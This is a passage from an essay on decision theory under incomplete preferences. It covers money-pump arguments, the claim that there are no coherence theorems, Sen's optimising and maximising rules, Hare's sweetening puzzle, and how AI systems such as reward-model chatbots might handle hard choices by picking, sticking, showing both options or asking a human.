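Refusing all four offers would leave them with law at no cost, but reasoning back from the last offer shows why the rule prevents this. They might accept the last offer, so refusing the third risks getting music minus $1, with no chance of anything better than music. The rule therefore requires them to accept the third offer. This means that at the second offer they would be choosing between law minus $2 and music, and might take either. Refusing the first offer therefore risks getting law minus $2, with no chance of anything better than law minus $1. So this time the rule requires them to pay $1 for something they could have had for free.

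The argument is ingenious, but the precaution rule is hard to accept. The person could refuse every offer, and the rule forbids this only because they might later choose badly, which is entirely up to them. Gustafsson lists ten principles behind the argument for completeness and six behind the argument that preferences must not form a cycle. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, acknowledge that money pumps against incomplete preferences need more assumptions than the best ones against cycles.

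### Remembering what you turned down

*There are no coherence theorems* offers the simplest reply, a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option you have already turned down. Someone who has given up A+ for B would refuse to swap B for A. The policy also stops the second pump. After turning down law minus $1, the person would not accept law minus $2, and after turning down music, they would not accept music minus $1. Refusing the first offer would therefore carry no risk.

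The policy never makes people act against their preferences, as long as those preferences are transitive and people know what offers are coming. Suppose it forced someone to keep B when they preferred A. Since they prefer A+ to A, they would also prefer A+ to B. Both A and B would then be worse than A+, so anyone who looked ahead would have kept A+.

Gustafsson objects that rules of this kind give weight to options that are no longer available. By the second swap A+ is gone, so the choice should depend only on B and A. This would be a strong objection if the rule told people to reject something they preferred. But here their preferences don't settle the choice, so they lose nothing by basing it on what they chose earlier.

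Others think that an earlier choice matters for its own sake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Broome argues that choosing music over law is also a decision against less attractive legal careers, so the question is already settled when one comes up. People can change their minds, even if this leaves them worse off, as long as they disown the earlier decision. Their position would be puzzling only if they endorsed both decisions at once.

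Chang thinks people can create reasons by committing themselves. When two careers, such as music and law, are on a par, their merits don't settle the choice. Someone who then commits to music gains a new reason to stay with it, which still applies if law becomes available again. This is plausible for careers and marriages, where commitment is part of success, but less so for choosing between two holidays. The policy of remembering rejected options requires no such commitment.

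People who follow the policy act as if they had a complete ranking only within one series of choices. Once they choose music, they act as if they ranked it above law, so a sceptic could say they have completed their preferences without admitting it. But suppose someone swaps A+ for B today and then refuses to swap B for A, while next year they start with B and swap it for A. No complete ranking that puts A+ above A fits both years, since B would have to be at least as good as A+, and A at least as good as B. Neither year's choices go against the person's preferences.

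### Do any theorems require completeness?

Writers on AI safety have often claimed that there are "coherence theorems", which show that an agent must act as if it were maximising expected utility or else risk choosing a strategy that is worse than another one available to it. *There are no coherence theorems* goes through the theorems they cite and finds that none of them shows this:

- Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem has completeness as one of its axioms and says nothing about losing out through trades.
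- Dutch book arguments are about bets that guarantee a loss, but they restrict an agent's beliefs, not its preferences.
- The complete class theorem does deal with strategies that are worse than others, but it assumes from the start that preferences are complete and transitive.

It can be rational to act without a complete ranking. Money-pump arguments still challenge this view, but their strength depends on their assumptions. Decision theory can also do without completeness. For example, *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026) calls completeness "highly artificial" and represents preferences with a family of utility functions, though it warns that assuming incompleteness needs careful justification.

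Even if Gustafsson is right, his view does little to justify reward models. He holds that completeness requires only that people can reach a ranking when they compare two options. They can do this without having ranked every pair in advance, much as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing all the answers. This requirement doesn't favour any particular ranking, so someone who puts law first and someone who puts music first both satisfy it. Even if annotators had to rank the blunt and gentle answers to be rational, they would not have to adopt the ranking that the reward model introduced in the phone-number example.

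### Two rules for choosing

People who cannot rank their options still need a way to choose. The economist Amartya Sen distinguishes *optimising*, which means choosing an option that is at least as good as every alternative, from *maximising*, which means choosing an option when no alternative is better.

| Options available | Allowed by optimising | Allowed by maximising |
|---|---|---|
| A+ and A | A+ | A+ |
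| A and B | None | A or B |
| A+, A and B | None | A+ or B |
| Three options in a cycle | None | None |

The two rules agree whenever the ranking is complete and transitive. When options are incommensurable, only maximising can still guide the choice. It always allows at least one option from a finite list, provided that no sequence of better options leads back to where it began. We can find an allowed option by starting anywhere and repeatedly moving to a better one. Since we can never return to an option we have left, we must eventually reach one that no other option beats.

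van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, conclude that examples like Raz's two careers need not show any problem for rational choice, and that they arguably do so only if the ranking is complete. One way to see this is that a complete ranking would have to treat each missing preference as indifference, which the small-improvement test rules out.

Chang's view lies between the two rules, allowing a choice between options that are on a par but not between incomparable ones. Raz thought that good reasons for each of two incommensurable options justify choosing either. Raz's view is more useful to someone who must act. A patient with two incomparable treatments still has to choose one, or go without treatment, which may be worse than either.

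Maximising allows both swaps in the first money pump if people apply it to one choice at a time. They can avoid this by applying it to whole plans. The person can plan to keep A+, swap once and end with B, or swap twice and end with A. Ending with A is worse than keeping A+, so maximising rules out the plan to swap twice. Someone who sticks to either of the other plans avoids the money pump.

Choosing a reward model's highest-scoring option can also satisfy the maximising rule. If the model meets Aumann's modest standard, scoring A above B whenever people prefer A to B, then people prefer no alternative to that option, because any alternative they preferred would have scored higher. A single score can therefore identify an acceptable option even when it misdescribes people's preferences, but it doesn't show whether other options were just as acceptable.

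### A better gamble that never gives a better result

Options can be hard to rank when their results depend on chance. In *Take the sugar*, Hare (2010) uses small improvements, which he calls "mild sweetening", to raise a puzzle about gambles.

Suppose A and B are the blunt and gentle answers to the cancer patient, and A+ and B+ are the same answers with the specialist nurse's phone number added. Chatbot X flips a fair coin and sends A+ on heads and B+ on tails. Chatbot Y uses the same flip but sends B on heads and A on tails. The numbers below are scores for informing and comforting, and the phone number adds a point to each score.

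| Chatbot | Heads | Tails | Average scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | A+ (5, 2) | B+ (2, 5) | 3.5, 3.5 |
| Y | B (1, 4) | A (4, 1) | 2.5, 2.5 |

X has a higher average on both scores. The result doesn't depend on these particular numbers. For any utility function u, the average lead of X over Y is

½[u(A+) − u(A)] + ½[u(B+) − u(B)]

If every function in a multi-utility set assigns higher utility to an answer when the phone number is added, both brackets are positive and X has higher expected utility than Y on every function. X is then the better gamble, even though it gives no better an answer than Y however the coin lands. If it lands heads, X gives A+ and Y gives B, and A+ is not better than B; if it lands tails, X gives B+ and Y gives A, and B+ is not better than A.

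Some philosophers think reason does not require us to prefer X. If we knew how the coin had landed, we would have no preference for X's answer over Y's. If we can be sure that we would have no preference once we knew everything, it seems permissible to have none now.

Francis and Gustafsson reply that we can't always adopt the attitude we would have with full information. Suppose one ticket pays A+ on heads and A on tails, and another does the reverse. We know we would prefer one ticket once the coin had landed, but we should be indifferent beforehand.

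They also give a positive argument for X. Suppose Y sent A on heads and B on tails instead. X would then give a better answer than Y however the coin landed. If swapping Y's answers makes no difference to its value, X must also be better than the original Y. Anyone who disagrees has to hold that it matters which side of the coin brings the blunt answer, although both sides are equally likely.

*Hard Choices Made Harder* shows that no decision theory that allows for incomplete preferences can satisfy a handful of plausible constraints at once, so there may be no way to keep every attractive principle here. But the case for X seems stronger, especially for a system that repeats the choice many times. With a thousand patients and a new coin flip for each, both chatbots would send about 500 blunt answers and 500 gentle ones, but X would include the phone number in all of them and Y in none.

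### Pick, stick, show both or ask

An AI system that recognises that two options are unranked could pick one at random, which is fast and takes little computation. Wang thinks this is entirely appropriate for choosing between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona, but not for the choice facing Sartre's student. Wang reports that Chang thinks there is something wrong with flipping a coin even for the holiday.

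Picking at random can also mean missing a good compromise. Francis and Gustafsson describe a job with a salary of $160,000 and 35 days of holiday. The alternative is a gamble with an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. The gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days, so someone who values both money and holiday at a steady rate would presumably prefer the first job, even if they did not prefer it to either of the other packages. A system should therefore look for a compromise before picking at random.

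A second possibility is to stick to an earlier choice. Suppose a travel agent program swaps a Lisbon booking with free breakfast for one in Barcelona, then swaps that for a Lisbon booking without breakfast. This is the first money pump, and ordinary changes in availability could produce it without anyone designing it. To avoid the second swap, the program would need a record of the bookings it had rejected. Past choices matter less for a chatbot that answers many patients, because sending one patient the blunt answer is no reason to send it to the next.

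The system could instead show both options and leave the choice to the user. This works well for choices about holidays and careers, where seeing both does no harm. It doesn't work for the cancer patient, because the blunt answer includes the survival figures that the gentle one leaves out for the patient's sake.

The remaining possibility is to ask a person to decide. Wang discusses two philosophers who argue that AI must allow for hard choices. Bryce Goodman holds that such choices set a "hard limit" on building AI that makes decisions. Chang argues that if machines are to share our values and choose for us, they should face hard choices too. When a machine faces one, it should "halt its processing and await human input". This fits Chang's view of commitment. If the reasons for each option have run out, more calculation won't help, and someone has to commit to one of them.

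Wang mainly objects that stopping to ask a human is often impractical, as with the self-driving car that keeps handing choices back to its driver. The same is probably true of automated trading and of some medical and military systems. Wang also objects that Chang does not explain why a machine must find the same choices hard that humans do, when we have never required this of ordinary software.

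These objections limit the proposal more than they refute it. Many choices are neither frequent nor urgent, and the person who lives with the result has a good claim to make them, even if they flip a coin. The more basic difficulty is detecting when to ask. A single score nearly always produces a winner, and Zhang and colleagues found that a narrow lead is a poor sign even of disagreement. Asking people about hard choices therefore requires a better way to recognise them.

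### Settling a choice by changing one's aims

People sometimes *resolve* a hard choice instead of just picking an option. Wang says this happens when deliberation takes someone from having no preference to having one, without any new facts. If Sartre's student thought carefully and decided to join the Free French, he would have changed his priorities and, in a sense, remade himself. If he flipped a coin, he would have made the choice without making it any less hard.

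Wang argues that current AI systems can't resolve hard choices because they can't revise their own aims in this way. A system with a set of reward functions could form a preference by dropping all but one, but this would be no less arbitrary than flipping a coin. Some programs do adjust their own reward models as they learn, but they do so within procedures that people designed for human purposes. Wang bases this judgement about known technology on expert opinion and doesn't claim to prove that it will always be true.

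It is also unclear whether developers should remove this limit. A system that could change its aims might adopt harmful ones, and its decisions would probably be harder to explain. Wang suggests that the system might only need to adjust its aims within certain boundaries, but admits that those boundaries would be hard to draw. Perhaps people should make some choices between values even if a machine could make them.

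The cancer patient's case supports that last point. Suppose a chatbot reflected on honesty and kindness and came to prefer the blunt answer. The choice would no longer be hard for the chatbot, but it would not have learned how much the patient wants to know.
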